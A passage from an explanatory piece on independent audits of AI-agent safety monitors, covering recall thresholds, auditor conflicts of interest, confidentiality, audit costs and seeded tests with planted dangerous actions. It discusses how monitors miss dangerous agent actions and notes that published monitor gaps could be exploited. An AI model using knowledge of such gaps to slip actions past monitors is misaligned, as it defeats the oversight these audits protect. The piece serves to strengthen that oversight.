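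The bank can set a threshold for its own use before the test, rather than rely on a universal number or the operator's discretion. It can base the threshold on how much damage a missed action could do and require the operator to meet it with a stated level of confidence. If the monitor falls short, the operator can argue for an exception, but somebody who gains nothing from the release should decide and record the reasons.

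### Conflicts of interest, confidentiality and cost

Experts with no stake in the result are hard to find. Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say rules on fees are not enough, because an auditor may expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. They want someone other than the developer to pay AAL-3 auditors, and they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

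Advocates of audits have interests too. Brundage and colleagues include people from METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI companies and could gain influence or work from an audit requirement. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. These connections are a reason to have someone else check the auditors' work, though they don't make the proposal wrong, and few people outside this small field could have written it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks the work of financial auditors, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI.

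Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. They worry that reviewers could take proprietary information to rivals, and a detailed report on a monitor's gaps could help someone exploit those gaps. The Illinois law therefore lets developers require auditors to work on their premises and restrict note-taking. Developers may also redact the published report, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits. This requirement is better for readers than the terms METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI. However, the law entitles state officials only to the redacted report, so they may be unable to judge whether the redactions hide a serious problem.

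Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. If an operator won't let anyone sample its unflagged sessions, the auditor would report that nobody has confirmed its recall, and the bank could weigh that against the 95% in the sales material.

Cost limits how much outsiders can check. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford a $1 million audit, but a start-up that builds agents on someone else's model may not be able to. Even a generous budget would not pay for the most informative measurements. Having an auditor review 5% of the operator's unflagged sessions, at five minutes each and $100 an hour, would cost about $4.2 million a month.

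Seeded tests run by outsiders take much less effort. The bank's auditor could write 60 dangerous actions that the operator has never seen and plant them over several months. If the monitor caught all 60, the bank would have 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of actions like those, without relying on the operator's choice of cases. The operator would have to agree to the test without knowing when it would happen or what it would contain.
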